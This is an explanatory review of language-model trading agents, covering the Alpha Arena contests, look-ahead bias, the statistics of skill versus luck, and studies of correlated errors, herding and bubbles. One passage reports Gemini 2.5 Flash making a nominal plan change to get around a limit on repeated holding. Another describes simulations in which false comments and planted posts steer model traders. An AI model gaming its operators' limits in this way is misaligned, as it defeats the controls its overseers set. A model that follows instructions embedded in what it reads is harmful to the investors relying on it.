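Kohli concludes that more varied models help with crowding, because agents with different views favour different stocks. In the simulation, the benefit was modest. Among agents with strong views, tailoring those views more closely to each client reduced the most extreme relative price movements between stocks by 15%. Switching to ten equal providers reduced them by only 5%, with a margin of error of 3 percentage points, perhaps because the providers' models still produced many of the same judgements. Having more providers clearly helped when one provider's model misinterpreted the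 news. An error affecting 80% of agents lowered the market by up to 1.05%, compared with 0.19% when it affected 10%.

These results all come from simulations, and Kohli's agents are programs that follow fixed rules, not language models. Other investors appear only through a formula for price impact, so none of them can learn to exploit the agents. This may make spreading out trades look more effective than it would be in practice. Cont and Wagalath cite research showing that traders can profit by shorting shares that a distressed fund has to sell and buying them back afterwards. If agents took five days to sell, such traders would have longer to act.

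The two-thirds figure also doesn't apply directly to a repeat of August 2007. It covers falls in the whole market, whereas the quant hedge funds' losses came mainly from shares moving relative to one another. The same three measures reduced the most extreme relative movements by only 24%. Kohli's agents also don't borrow, unlike the hedge funds.

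## Alpha Arena: language models trading with real money

In October 2025 Nof1, a US research company, gave six language models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrencies on a public exchange. It called the contest Alpha Arena, and other groups have since run similar ones. Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* argues that fixed tests soon end up in models' training data, and that real markets are a better way to see how models make decisions under risk.

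### What the models could see and do

The first season lasted 17 days. The six entrants were Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek V3.1 from China, and GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro from the United States. They traded perpetual futures, contracts that follow the price of a coin and never expire, on six cryptocurrencies including bitcoin. Traders can go long to bet on a rise or short to bet on a fall, and the contest capped leverage at 20:1, according to Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026).

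Every two to three minutes, each model went through the same steps:

1. It received recent prices, trading volumes and indicators calculated from them, such as moving averages, along with its cash, open positions and results so far.
2. It chose to open a position, close one or hold.
3. For a new position, it set the size and leverage, stated its confidence from 0 to 1, and wrote an exit plan with a price for taking profits and a price for cutting losses.
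4. Nof1's software sent the order to the exchange.

All six models got the same prompts, which included no news, and traded without human intervention. Their only record of past decisions was their open positions and exit plans, so they couldn't review losing trades and change their approach.

On 19 October, Claude Sonnet 4.5 bought 0.62 bitcoin at about $108,000 each, a position worth more than six times its account. Over the next 16 hours, its next 443 decisions were all to hold. The price then reached the target of $111,000 and the position closed automatically. Bitcoin had risen by less than 3%, but the trade earned about $1,840 before fees, or 18% of the account. Claude's account was up 23% just before the sale, but it finished the season with a heavy loss.

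### Season 1 results

ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* gives final balances in dollars. Sina gives percentage returns, which the last column converts into dollars.

| Model | Final balance, ForkLog | Final balance, from Sina's percentages |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | $12,231 | $12,232 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | $10,489 | $10,489 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $5,799 | $6,919 |
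| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $5,445 | $4,329 |
| Grok 4 | $4,208 | $5,470 |
| GPT-5 | $4,126 | $3,734 |

The two sources agree on the winners and on GPT-5's last place, but they rank Gemini and Grok in opposite order. Their balances for the losing models differ by up to about $1,260. Asianet Newsable, citing the South China Morning Post, supports Sina's figure for GPT-5. On either set of figures, the six accounts together lost 28 to 30% of their money.

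### The market as the opponent

The models traded against other users of the exchange, whereas in poker they would have played against one another. Every long position in a futures contract has a matching short position, so trading these contracts is zero-sum before fees, but all six models could have made money at once. The roughly $17,000 they lost went to the other users and to the exchange in fees.

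Their accounts were also far too small to move prices noticeably. When Claude bought its 0.62 bitcoin, traders on that exchange had about 25,500 bitcoin in open contracts, roughly 41,000 times as much. If Nof1 had entered ten more copies of Claude, the other models would have seen practically the same prices and could have earned the same returns. In Game Arena, by contrast, a duplicate entrant can change all the other models' ratings.

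Alpha Arena is therefore close to a static evaluation as Trivedi and colleagues define it, because the situations a model faced hardly depended on what it did. Unlike an ordinary benchmark, it has no answers known in advance and never repeats. Studying how agents respond to one another's trades requires much larger accounts or a simulated market in which the agents move prices.

### Fees and overtrading

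A trader with no skill should roughly break even before costs and lose money after them. In Nof1's early trial runs, fees dominated the results because the models traded too often and took profits too small to cover the cost of trading. Nof1 then rewrote the prompt to require exit plans and encourage fewer, larger trades.

Exchanges charge fees on the size of the position, so leverage multiplies their effect on the account. If opening and closing a position costs 0.1% of its value, and each position is twice the size of the account, every trade costs 0.2% of the account. Sina reports that Qwen made 43 trades in Season 1 and Gemini made 238. At 0.2% per trade, fees would have taken about 8% of Qwen's account and about 38% of Gemini's. The real difference was probably smaller, because Qwen's positions were often several times as large as Gemini's.

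Trading infrequently did not guarantee success. Grok 4 usually traded least in the trial runs, and it lost about half its money in the season. Fees explain why a group of unskilled traders would lose money on average, but separating losses due to fees from losses due to bad bets would require a breakdown of each account.

### The season on US stocks

Nof1 ran a second contest, Season 1.5, for two weeks from 20 November 2025. The eight entrants included the Chinese model Kimi K2 and a "mystery model" that turned out to be Grok 4.20. They traded US technology stocks, or more precisely, according to Sina, tokens that track the stocks' prices. Each system entered four separate contests with a new $10,000 in each. ForkLog describes the formats:

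| Contest | Special condition |
|---|---|
| New Baseline | Access to news, memory and a chance to improve its own approach |
| Monk Mode | Focus on preserving capital |
| Situational Awareness | Can see the other models' results and its own rank |
| Max Leverage | Must use high leverage on every trade |

The 32 accounts together lost about a third of their money, and only six made a profit, according to a Bloomberg report carried by ThinkAdvisor. Grok 4.20 did best, gaining 34.59% in Situational Awareness and 12.11% over all four contests, so it averaged about 4.6% in the other three. It made 158 trades in its best contest, while Qwen made 1,418 under the same prompt.

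The models' ranking changed almost completely between the seasons. The Season 1.5 figures below come from Aigazine, which listed five accounts shortly after the contest ended.

| Developer | Season 1 | Season 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Qwen3-Max, 1st, +22% | Qwen3-Max, 4th, −40% |
| DeepSeek | V3.1, 2nd, +5% | V3.1, 5th, −41% |
| xAI | Grok 4, 4th or 5th, −45 to −58% | Grok 4.20, 1st, +11% |
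| OpenAI | GPT-5, 6th, −59 to −63% | GPT-5.1, 2nd, −11% |

Upgrades may have helped Grok and GPT, but the same Qwen and DeepSeek models competed both times and went from making a profit to losing two fifths of their money. The asset, the prompts and the market conditions had all changed, so we can't tell which of these mattered.

General ability was a poor predictor of results in Season 1. AutoBench, a broad ranking of language models from the same period, put GPT-5.1 first and GPT-5 just behind it. GPT-5 came last in Season 1, although GPT-5.1 came second in Season 1.5. *Agentic Quantitative Trading* (Guo, 2026), a broader review, also finds that strong models and good forecasts don't reliably produce good results in live trading.

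Season 2 had not started by 27 November 2026, according to Sina. Nof1 plans to enter its own models, with web search and more time to reason. SUI Group, which co-led a $15 million investment in Nof1, argues the first contests proved that trading requires purpose-built models and infrastructure. No purpose-built model took part, so the contests could not have tested this.

### Why backtests mislead for language models

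Testing a model on past prices would be cheaper and could cover many years, but the model's training data may include what happened next. ThinkAdvisor gives the example of asking a model in 2026 how it would have traded in March 2020. Researchers call this look-ahead bias, the use of information that was not available at the time. In an ordinary backtest, a programmer can prevent it by removing later data from the input, but there is no simple way to remove what a language model learned about later events in training.

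*AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys experiments on the problem. In one, a model cited COVID-19 as a risk when it read companies' earnings calls from 2019, and telling it to ignore later knowledge didn't help. In another, models recalled exact index levels from before their training data ended and worked out companies' hidden names from small clues. A third, *Profit Mirage*, found that trading agents' Sharpe ratios were 51 to 62% lower after their training data ended. Another team found signs of hindsight in all six of the 2026 models it tested.

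Some trading strategies do well in backtests even without look-ahead bias. Ren and colleagues describe a project that trained a separate model for each year, using only text published by that year. Its trading strategy had a Sharpe ratio of 0.95, compared with 1.53 and 1.76 for two models without that restriction. At least 54 to 62% of the apparent skill therefore didn't depend on hindsight.

Developers can avoid the bias by testing a model only on prices from after its training data ends, as Lopez-Lira and Tang did with GPT-4. For a new model, this leaves just a few months of prices. If a developer tries many strategies on those months and keeps the best one, much of that strategy's performance will be luck. *Hard to Fool* (Zhang, 2026) describes a system in which a language model proposes strategies and separate code then tests them on three successive periods, the last of which the system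 can use only once. One strategy had Sharpe ratios near 3 in the first two periods and 0.26 in the last.

### How long it takes to tell skill from luck

Live trading prevents look-ahead bias, but it takes a long time to produce evidence. Statisticians commonly judge whether an average return could be luck by its t-statistic, the average divided by its margin of uncertainty. A value of about 2 is the usual threshold. For a trading strategy,

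expected t-statistic ≈ S × √T

where S is the true yearly Sharpe ratio, based on returns above the risk-free rate, and T is the number of years.

| True Sharpe ratio | Time needed for an expected t of 2 | Expected t after 17 days |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16 years | 0.11 |
| 1 | 4 years | 0.22 |
| 2 | 1 year | 0.43 |
| 3 | 5 months | 0.65 |

A Sharpe ratio of 1 sustained over many years would be a very good record for a fund. A trader this good would still have only about an even chance of passing the threshold after four years, and would need about eight years to have an 80% chance. Over 17 days, the same trader would make money about 59% of the time, compared with 50% for someone with no skill and no costs, so a 17-day profit is almost worthless as evidence of skill.

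Leverage enlarges returns without making them better evidence of skill. If a coin's price has a volatility of 50% a year and a trader holds positions worth four times the account, one standard deviation of the 17-day return is about 43%. Under those conditions, Qwen's 22% gain would be unremarkable for a trader with no skill.

For a given Sharpe ratio, the strength of the evidence depends on how much time passes, so making a decision every two minutes doesn't solve the problem. Running many copies of a model would average out the randomness in its choices, but the copies would all face the same prices. Mammadli and colleagues could repeat each match between language models about 150 times, but nobody can rerun October 2025 with different market news.

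The group's losses are harder to attribute to luck. If each of the 32 results in Season 1.5 were an independent coin toss, six or fewer would be profitable about once in 3,700 tries, but the results were far from independent because eight systems traded the same few stocks in the same two weeks. A count of 11 trading contests by the blog Flat Circle, cited by ThinkAdvisor, is better evidence because it covers different contests and markets. At least one model made a profit in every contest, which luck alone would usually produce, but the median model made money in only two.

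The contests also need a market benchmark. Sina points out that Season 1 had no comparison with holding bitcoin. Ren and colleagues describe how much such a comparison can matter. In *DeepFund*, only one of nine models made money over 24 trading days, but the S&P 500 fell by 6.9% in that time. The first version of *StockBench* reported that most models failed to beat a buy-and-hold strategy, but the revised version reported that most succeeded.

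### Six weeks of currency trading

HKU Business School's *Testing AI in the Real World* (2026) reports on a longer contest with newer models. Starting in April 2026, ten models traded currencies, precious metals and a stock index on live market data for six weeks. Each had $100,000 and the same tools and leverage settings, and the researchers didn't prescribe a strategy. The announcement doesn't specify whether the money was real.

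Alibaba's Qwen3.5 Plus gained the most, 9.9%, and DeepSeek V3.2 lost the most, 15.1%. Kimi K2.5 and ByteDance's Seed-2.0-Lite also did well, GPT-5.4 roughly broke even, and Claude Opus 4.6 had one of the larger losses. One passage lists Kimi K2.5 as having the strongest return, which conflicts with the reported results. The researchers note that the models' ranking in trading doesn't fully match their ranking on the school's reasoning tests.

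The three most successful models each made between 500 and 800 trades. DeepSeek, Claude and Gemini 3.1 Pro each made more than 1,000, while Grok 4.1 Fast made only about 200. Neither more trading nor more risk reliably brought higher returns. DeepSeek and Gemini used relatively high leverage, and their accounts fell further from their peaks.

Luck could have produced a spread this large. Among ten equally skilled, independent traders, the best and worst results are typically about three standard deviations apart. A gap of 25 percentage points over six weeks would then require a yearly volatility of only about 24%, which leveraged currency traders can easily reach. HKU Business School warns against treating the results as a measure of long-term investment ability.

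### What the contests reveal about adaptation

Other traders had little reason to respond to the models. Nof1 published the models' reasoning during Season 1, so anyone could have copied the models or traded against them, but there was little money to be made from a $10,000 account. The contests test whether a model can find profits that well-equipped competitors have missed, but they can't measure how quickly those profits would shrink once competitors noticed, which McLean and Pontiff estimated for published predictors.

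The Situational Awareness contest came closest to testing whether models adapt to one another. A rival's rank is little help in predicting tomorrow's share prices. Models would mainly use it to decide how much risk to take, since one in last place might gamble to catch up. Grok 4.20 did much better in this contest than in its other three, but Sina notes that nobody can tell whether it changed its trading because it saw the rankings. Finding out would take many paired runs, with and without the rankings.

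The evidence about the models' habits is much stronger, because each model made thousands of decisions and Nof1 saw the same patterns in several runs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rarely went short. Qwen took the largest positions and reported the highest confidence, while GPT-5 reported the lowest. Reported confidence seemed unrelated to results. Rivals could exploit these predictable habits if such models managed enough money to make it worthwhile.

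The models were also sensitive to small changes in their instructions. When Nof1 listed prices from newest to oldest, several models read them in the opposite order, even though the prompt explained the ordering. In another test, Nof1 barred Gemini 2.5 Flash from holding more than three times in a row. The model made a nominal change to its plan to get around the limit, then went back to holding. A model's ranking may therefore partly reflect how well it suits a particular prompt.

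### What professional traders expect

The models in the 2025 contests are now out of date, and their losses don't show how well today's much stronger models would do. But better models won't necessarily earn more, because other traders can use them too.

St. Clair (2026), in *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts*, reports that professionals interviewed in November 2026 were still sceptical of handing over control. They expected the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships to keep traders employed for a while. Their view is partly about trust and accountability, which a profitable contest result wouldn't settle. Firms are adopting AI for other work, though. Lyudvig (2026), in *AI Adoption Accelerates in Capital Markets, but Autonomy Remains Limited*, reports that nearly half of those surveyed have generative AI in production.

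The cryptocurrency industry is more enthusiastic. In *Who's trading your crypto?* (Ang, 2026), Alex Svanevik, head of the data company Nansen, predicts that trading through agents rather than by clicking buttons on a screen will be the norm by 2028. People may well use agents to place their orders even if the agents can't beat the market.

Public contests may also understate what trading agents can do. Jim Moran, who writes Flat Circle, told Bloomberg that the same agents should do better inside a large hedge fund, with access to its research and faster, cheaper trading. Alexander Izydorczyk, a former head of data science at the hedge fund Coatue, has found no trading bot with a lasting edge, but expects anyone who builds one to keep quiet about it. Publicity would attract the kind of copying that cut the returns of published stock predictors, so developers are least likely to enter their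 most successful agents in a public contest.

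## Language-model traders that make the same mistakes

The accounts in Alpha Arena were too small to move prices, so it made no difference to the market whether the models agreed. Agreement would matter if many investors handed large sums to similar models. The quant funds of August 2007 lost money together because they held similar positions and cut their risk in similar ways. Language models could also misjudge the same share at the same moment, because companies train them on overlapping data by similar methods. Testing one model at a time shows how often that model is wrong, but not whether other models are wrong on the same occasions.

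### The error that more traders can't remove

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, split each trader's action into a part that corrects mispricing and a remainder. Suppose a share is worth $120 but trades at $100, and a model typically buys one share for every dollar by which the price is too low. The gap then accounts for 20 shares. If the model actually buys 26, the remainder is 6, perhaps because the price has been rising. In symbols,

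aᵢ = λᵢ × G + rᵢ

where aᵢ is trader i's order, G is the gap between value and price, λᵢ is the trader's typical response to each dollar of the gap, and rᵢ is the remainder. The remainder isn't necessarily a mistake, since a model may have good reasons to respond to a trend or to run short of cash.

If the remainders are independent, some traders buy too much while others buy too little, and most of the excess cancels out. To see what happens when they are correlated, let N be the number of traders, σ² the variance of each remainder and ρ the average correlation between two traders' remainders. The variance of the sum of all the remainders is made up of N variances of σ² and N(N − 1) covariances of ρσ². Dividing by N² gives the variance of the average:

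[Nσ² + N(N − 1)ρσ²] / N² = (1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

The term (1 − ρ)σ²/N shrinks towards zero as more traders join, but ρσ² doesn't depend on N, so the variance of the average can't fall below ρσ² however many traders there are. If ρ is 0.5, the average of ten traders has 55% of the variance of a single trader, and the average of a thousand still has just over 50%.

An upgrade can reduce each trader's variance and still raise this floor. Suppose a new model cuts σ² from 10 to 8 but raises ρ from 0.3 to 0.5. The floor then rises from 3 to 4, but a benchmark that tests one copy would show only the drop in σ².

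### Whether more capable models act more alike

Ross and colleagues gave seven models the same 64 trading scenarios, which differed in the gap, the recent price trend, volatility and analysts' views. They averaged each model's response over five attempts, removed the part that the gap explained, and correlated what was left between the models in each of the 21 pairs.

Pairs of more capable models had more similar remainders, whether the researchers measured capability by MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, or by Elo ratings from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on models' answers. Whether two models came from the same company made no statistically significant difference. The remainder of a single model had a variance of about 0.021. For a mixed group, however large, the variance would not fall below about 0.010, roughly half that of one model.

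From these results, Ross and colleagues conclude that using models from more companies does not address the main cause of correlated behaviour. But the evidence about companies is thin. The paper lists eight models, two from each of four companies, and any seven of them contain only three pairs from the same company. With so few pairs, it would be easy to miss a moderate effect.

The link with capability is also less certain than its p-values of 0.001 or below suggest. Each model appears in six of the 21 pairs, so one unusual model could affect many of them. Random variation may explain part of the pattern. If weaker models respond more erratically, five attempts won't average out all the noise, and the remaining noise lowers the measured correlation between two models even if they have the same underlying tendencies. Finally, the argument that better models create more risk depends on ρσ²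 rising with capability. The study shows that ρ rises, but it doesn't show that ρσ² does, because it gives a single floor for the whole panel.

### A market with accurate and false information

Ross and colleagues next simulated a market in one asset over 100 rounds. The asset's true value started at 100, jumped to 120 after a third of the rounds and fell to 90 after another third. Some traders bought and sold at random, and the rest were copies of one language model. Each copy received recent prices, its own cash and share holdings, and a noisy estimate of the true value. The price moved with the balance of buy and sell orders.

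The researchers measured the tracking error, which is the average distance between the price and the true value. For all three models they tried, this error fell steadily as copies of the model replaced random traders. The models agreed on roughly the right value, so their combined orders corrected the price faster.

In another version, every model trader read eight comments each round, all saying the estimate of the asset's value was 25 to 30% too high. When the true value jumped to 120, an agent that followed the comments would estimate it at about 92 to 96 and, with the price still near 100, would sell when it should buy. Tracking error rose with the number of model traders, and when they made up the whole market, it was five to seven times as large as with random traders alone. Neutral comments did not have this effect.

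| Model | Shares ordered per $1 of mispricing | Tracking error without commentary | Orders in the right direction with false commentary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite or Flash | 1.51 | 1.33 | 68% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.25 | 1.69 | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.15 | 2.10 | 42% |

The figures are for markets without random traders. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable of the three, did worst on both measures. Without the false comments, this was because it placed smaller orders, so prices took longer to catch up with the true value. Three models are too few to establish a trend, and the researchers ran each condition only five times without the comments and three times with them.

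The comments also told the agents to trade on the lower estimate, so the experiment partly measures how readily models follow instructions in what they read. Every agent read comments from the same pool, and no version gave agents conflicting false reports that might have cancelled out. The market also had no well-informed rival. In a real market, such a trader could ignore the comments and buy the underpriced asset, profiting at the models' expense and pushing the price back up. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of adaptation could reduce or increase the effects they found.

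A false news headline can cause a similar problem. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, found that three newer models all sold their entire position after reading one. In their simulated market, 400 agents that reacted this way crashed the price in every run, partly because they all sold at almost the same time, each in a single order. Adding automatic halts and loss limits outside the models prevented the crash.

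A rival could also supply the false information deliberately. Ren and colleagues describe a simulation in which a trading program controlled a language model that posted on a social feed. The program learned to mislead another trader that relied on the sentiment of the feed's posts, and raised its own profit by about 50%.

### The effective number of agents

A group's correlation is easier to interpret as the number of independent agents that would give the same benefit from averaging. The average of N independent agents has a variance of σ²/N. Setting σ²/N_eff equal to the variance of the correlated group and solving for N_eff, the effective number of agents, gives

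N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

| Correlation ρ | 10 agents | 100 agents | No limit on agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | No limit |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.4 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.7 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

With a correlation of even 0.1 between agents, a group of any size counts as no more than ten independent agents. The formula for this limit comes from survey sampling and assumes that every pair has the same correlation and every agent has the same variance.

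*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) measured this number in a market where agents bet on the answers to questions. Each question had a right and a wrong answer, and the price of each answer rose as agents bought it. The agents were copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta. They took turns, saw the current prices and bet when their stated confidence exceeded the price.

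The correlation between two copies' errors was 0.70, so ten copies counted as about 1.4 independent forecasters. Markets of 5 to 40 copies were right on 66.0 to 69.6% of questions, compared with 70.2% for a copy working alone. These differences are within the margins of error, so the markets had no detectable benefit. By contrast, a majority vote among eleven independent forecasters, each right 70% of the time, would be right about 92% of the time.

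Mixing different models helped somewhat. Across four families of similar size, the average correlation was 0.68 between copies of the same model and 0.40 between different models. Ross and colleagues explain in an appendix why mixing has limited value. They divide the remainder into a part common to one model family, a part common to all traders and a part specific to each trader. Averaging over several families reduces the family part but leaves the part common to all traders.

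Applying this to the prediction-market figures would make 40% of the variance common to all models, 28% common to one family and 32% individual. With four equally common families and no limit on the number of agents, the floor would be 0.40 + 0.28/4 = 0.47 of a single agent's variance, so the whole group would be equivalent to only 2.1 independent agents.

### Whether preference training causes the correlation

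Begin and colleagues attribute much of the correlation to preference training, which developers use to make models more helpful. They compared versions of the same models before and after direct preference optimisation, a form of this training that uses pairs of answers to make a model more likely to give the preferred one.

| Model | Correlation before | Correlation after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
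|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3, 8 billion parameters | 0.56 | 0.80 | 64.4% | 66.7% |
| Tulu 3, 70 billion parameters | 0.47 | 0.75 | 67.9% | 78.1% |
| Llama 3 8B, trained at Princeton | 0.18 | 0.64 | 54.3% | 58.8% |

The correlation increased in all three comparisons, which is good evidence that preference training raised it. The Princeton model's figures are the hardest to interpret because the model was barely better than guessing before the training. Random guesses are uncorrelated, so its starting correlation is probably too low.

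Some of the correlation is consistency. If a model always gave the same answer to the same question, its copies would have perfectly correlated errors even if they were right 90% of the time. Preference training makes a model settle on one answer more often, which isn't necessarily bad. The larger Tulu model became much more accurate as well as more correlated, so the later version is better for a user who needs a single answer. But running more copies of it would do little to catch its remaining errors.

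Raising the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's replies are, also reduced the correlation between copies of Llama 3.1 8B. Raising it from 0.3 to 1.0 lowered the correlation from 0.85 to 0.54 with little change in accuracy. At a temperature of 1.5, the correlation fell to 0.21, but accuracy dropped from about 70% to 62%.

All of these correlations may be inflated because the questions came from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions that different models may have picked up from the same kinds of text. In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) tested frontier models on real future events and also found that many made highly correlated predictions. The best groups combined models that were accurate but less alike. Grok 4 was especially useful because its predictions were less correlated with those of other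 models.

### Federal Reserve experiments on herding

Hansen and Lee (2026), two economists at the US Federal Reserve, reached a more reassuring result in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*. They studied herding, which means ignoring one's own information to follow other traders. They repeated a 2009 laboratory experiment on 32 finance professionals in London, replacing the people with four language models.

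In the experiment, an asset starts at a price of 50 and will turn out to be worth either 0 or 100. Traders act one after another, and the price adjusts after each trade. Each trader sees what earlier traders did and receives a private signal that is right 70% of the time. In one version, the price reflects all earlier trades, so traders should always follow their own signals. In another, the price adjusts too slowly, so following the crowd is sometimes more profitable.

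The professionals acted on their own signals in 46% of decisions in the first version and 51% in the second. The models did so in 61% and 97%. They never herded, even though herding would have been more profitable in 37% of their decisions in the slow-price version.

This independence came partly from a mistake. In one session, four of the six earlier traders had bought and one had sold, but the price had risen only to 62. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned that the asset was worth 70 after a good signal and 30 after a bad one. The earlier trades raised the correct values to 96 and 83, but the model ignored them. It should have bought in either case. When Hansen and Lee told the models when herding was optimal, they herded in 47% of decisions, and their average earnings in this version roughly quadrupled.

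In another variation, Hansen and Lee changed the signals from white for good news and blue for bad to red for good news and green for bad. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then traded in the wrong direction in every decision. If many investors had been using that model, they would not have needed to see one another's trades to make the same mistake. Claude 3.7 Sonnet behaved much as before, so a newer model may correct an older one's error.

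### Fund redemptions in the ECB working paper

*Ex Machina*, a European Central Bank working paper by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, found that copies of one model can also disagree. In its simulation, 30 separate copies of DeepSeek-R1 invested in a fund, and each had to choose whether to withdraw its money now or stay. Withdrawals force the fund to sell assets at a discount, which hurts those who stay.

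If the fund's prospects are poor, everyone should leave, and if they are very good, everyone should stay. The copies chose correctly in both cases. In between, the best choice depends on what the others do. At one intermediate level, staying is the better choice only if no more than 13 of the other 29 investors leave. The copies usually calculated such limits correctly but disagreed about what the others would do. Some expected everyone to stay, some expected everyone to leave, and others planned for the worst case. As a result, some left and others stayed, even though they all had the same prompt and the temperature was zero.

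When Anand and colleagues gave each investor a slightly different private estimate of the fund's prospects, this disagreement disappeared. Every copy at the level they examined now reasoned that investors would leave if their estimate fell below a certain threshold. Despite this shared reasoning, 16 left and 14 stayed in that round because their estimates differed.

Simpler programs that learned by trial and error did make a common mistake. When the fund could fail and pay nothing, they often withdrew even though staying paid more on average. Each failure lowered a program's estimate of what staying was worth. Once the estimate fell below the safe payment for leaving, the program rarely tried staying again, so it had little chance to correct the estimate. In further runs, programs that gave more weight to recent results abandoned the better choice sooner.

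### Mixed markets in *Machine Spirits*

In the Federal Reserve experiment, the asset's final value did not depend on what traders believed. Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, used a market where beliefs largely determine the price. Six agents forecast the next price over 50 periods, and the current price is

(average forecast + 3) / 1.05

where 3 is the average dividend and 5% is the interest rate. If everyone forecasts 60, the price is 60, which is also the value that the dividends justify. If everyone forecasts 100, the price is about 98, so an excessive forecast comes close to proving itself right. When people played this game in an earlier study, bubbles formed in five of six markets, with prices rising far above 60 before they crashed.

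Saxena and colleagues first tested 15 models, filling each market with copies of a single model. GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Flash stayed at or very near the correct value of 60. Five models, including o3 and Qwen3-14B, produced bubbles, and the remaining seven neither formed bubbles nor forecast accurately. The risk of a bubble did not fall steadily as models became more capable. Models needed some skill to extrapolate a rising trend, while the three that stayed near 60 could work out the correct value.

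The researchers then put six different models in one market. Only two of the six had formed bubbles in markets of their own, yet bubbles appeared in about half of the 50 runs, sometimes after a long calm period. Prices rose higher than they could have if GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash had kept forecasting 60.

Six different models also made some of the same errors. The error common to the whole group made up 41% of the average agent's squared error, so averaging the six forecasts helped about as much as averaging 2.4 independent ones.

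Saxena and colleagues studied this adaptation more closely by grouping one newer model with five copies of Qwen3-14B. GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash each began at 60, then started to follow the trend.

| Newer model | Its average earnings per period | Average for the Qwen copies |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 535.5 | 387.9 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 320.1 | 405.8 |

Gemini 3 Flash tried to predict the others' forecasts and earned more than they did, but it made bubbles form and burst faster. GPT-5 Mini adapted more cautiously, which reduced the price swings, but it earned less than its rivals. The game isn't zero-sum, because agents earn money for accurate forecasts, not from one another. Even so, testing each model only against copies of itself would have shown both staying near 60, without revealing how differently they respond to less disciplined opponents.

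Most of the frontier models showed some knowledge of the original human experiment, which may have helped them find the right price. None showed knowledge of how high the bubbles had risen, so they were not just repeating the old results. Saxena and colleagues tried only one combination of six different models, so the finding on instability is narrow. Every market with five copies of Qwen3-14B produced a bubble.

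### Why the experiments disagree

The studies gave the models different information and measured different things.

| Study | What the agents knew | What the study measured |
|---|---|---|
| Ross and colleagues | The same news, with similar estimates of value | Similar responses and pricing errors |
| Begin and colleagues | The same questions and market prices | Errors on the same questions |
| Hansen and Lee | Independent private signals and past trades | Copying other traders |
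| Anand and colleagues | The same facts, or private estimates | Agreement on whether to leave |
| Saxena and colleagues | The same price history | Bubbles in the price |

Hansen and Lee had a computer draw each trader's signal independently, so models that relied on their signals acted on different information. In a real market, a model may have to produce the signal itself by reading a company's report. If a thousand investors use the same model to read it, they may all receive the same wrong signal, and each would still pass a test for herding, because none copies the others. Hansen and Lee raise this possibility.

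Correlation also depends on the kind of decision. A factual question has the same answer whatever other agents think, so copies of a model that believe the same falsehood will be wrong together. In the fund experiment, the investors knew the same facts but had no obvious way to predict one another, so small differences in their reasoning led to opposite choices. Price feedback can create correlation even between models that start with different habits, as when GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash joined a trend that other models had begun. The formula for the effective number assumes ρ is fixed, so a ρ measured before trading starts may be too low once agents respond to the price.

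Ross and colleagues found that agreement among the models improved prices when the models were given good information and made prices worse when the information was false. Markets with real money might show which situation is more common, but Ren and colleagues found no study that had applied standard measures of herding to live trading by AI agents.

### Prompts, personas and different evidence

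A firm that wants independent opinions from one model could try giving each copy a different persona, such as a cautious banker or a sceptical economist. In the prediction market, Begin and colleagues assigned ten roles, including a sceptic and an expert in the subject. *Multiperspectivity as a Resource for Narrative Similarity Prediction* (2026) compared sets of personas at judging which stories are alike, and found that the more the personas differed, the less similar their errors were. The table uses the formula to convert the correlations into effective numbers for groups of ten.

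| Change | Correlation | Effective number among ten |
|---|---|---|
| Ten different roles | 0.60 to 0.44 | 1.6 to 2.0 |
| Different temperature settings | 0.60 to 0.45 | 1.6 to 2.0 |
| More distinct personas, story task | 0.46 to 0.39 | 1.9 to 2.2 |
| Different models instead of copies | 0.68 to 0.40 | 1.4 to 2.2 |

All four changes helped, but ten agents still counted as fewer than three independent ones in every case. Assigning roles had no clear effect on the prediction market's accuracy, and varying the temperature may have lowered it slightly. In the story task, the more distinct personas were less accurate individually, and their majority vote was no more accurate than the other set's.

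A much larger test found almost no independence between forecasts from the same model. *Prompting for Policy* (Iadisernia and Camassa, 2025) gave GPT-4o 2,368 personas with backgrounds in economics and asked for the forecasts that professionals make in a European Central Bank survey. The standard deviation of forecasts for the following year's inflation was typically 0.04 percentage points among the personas and 0.24 among the human experts. In a typical round, at least half of the personas gave exactly the same figure.

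Removing the personas made no measurable difference to accuracy. But the human panel was only about as accurate as GPT-4o, so wider disagreement does not guarantee a more accurate average. People can also share mistaken assumptions.

Hansen and Lee tried five profiles, including a professional trader and an automated adviser. In the version where traders should always follow their signals, the profiles changed how often the models followed them, but none produced herding. The models did not take the profiles into account in their written reasoning.

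Personas have a clearer effect on opinions. *More Is Not More* (2026) found that they substantially widened the range of views models expressed in simulations. A simple description of each persona produced most of the gain, and adding more personas helped more than adding detail to each one. But a model can express many opinions about a company and still misread the same figure in its accounts every time.

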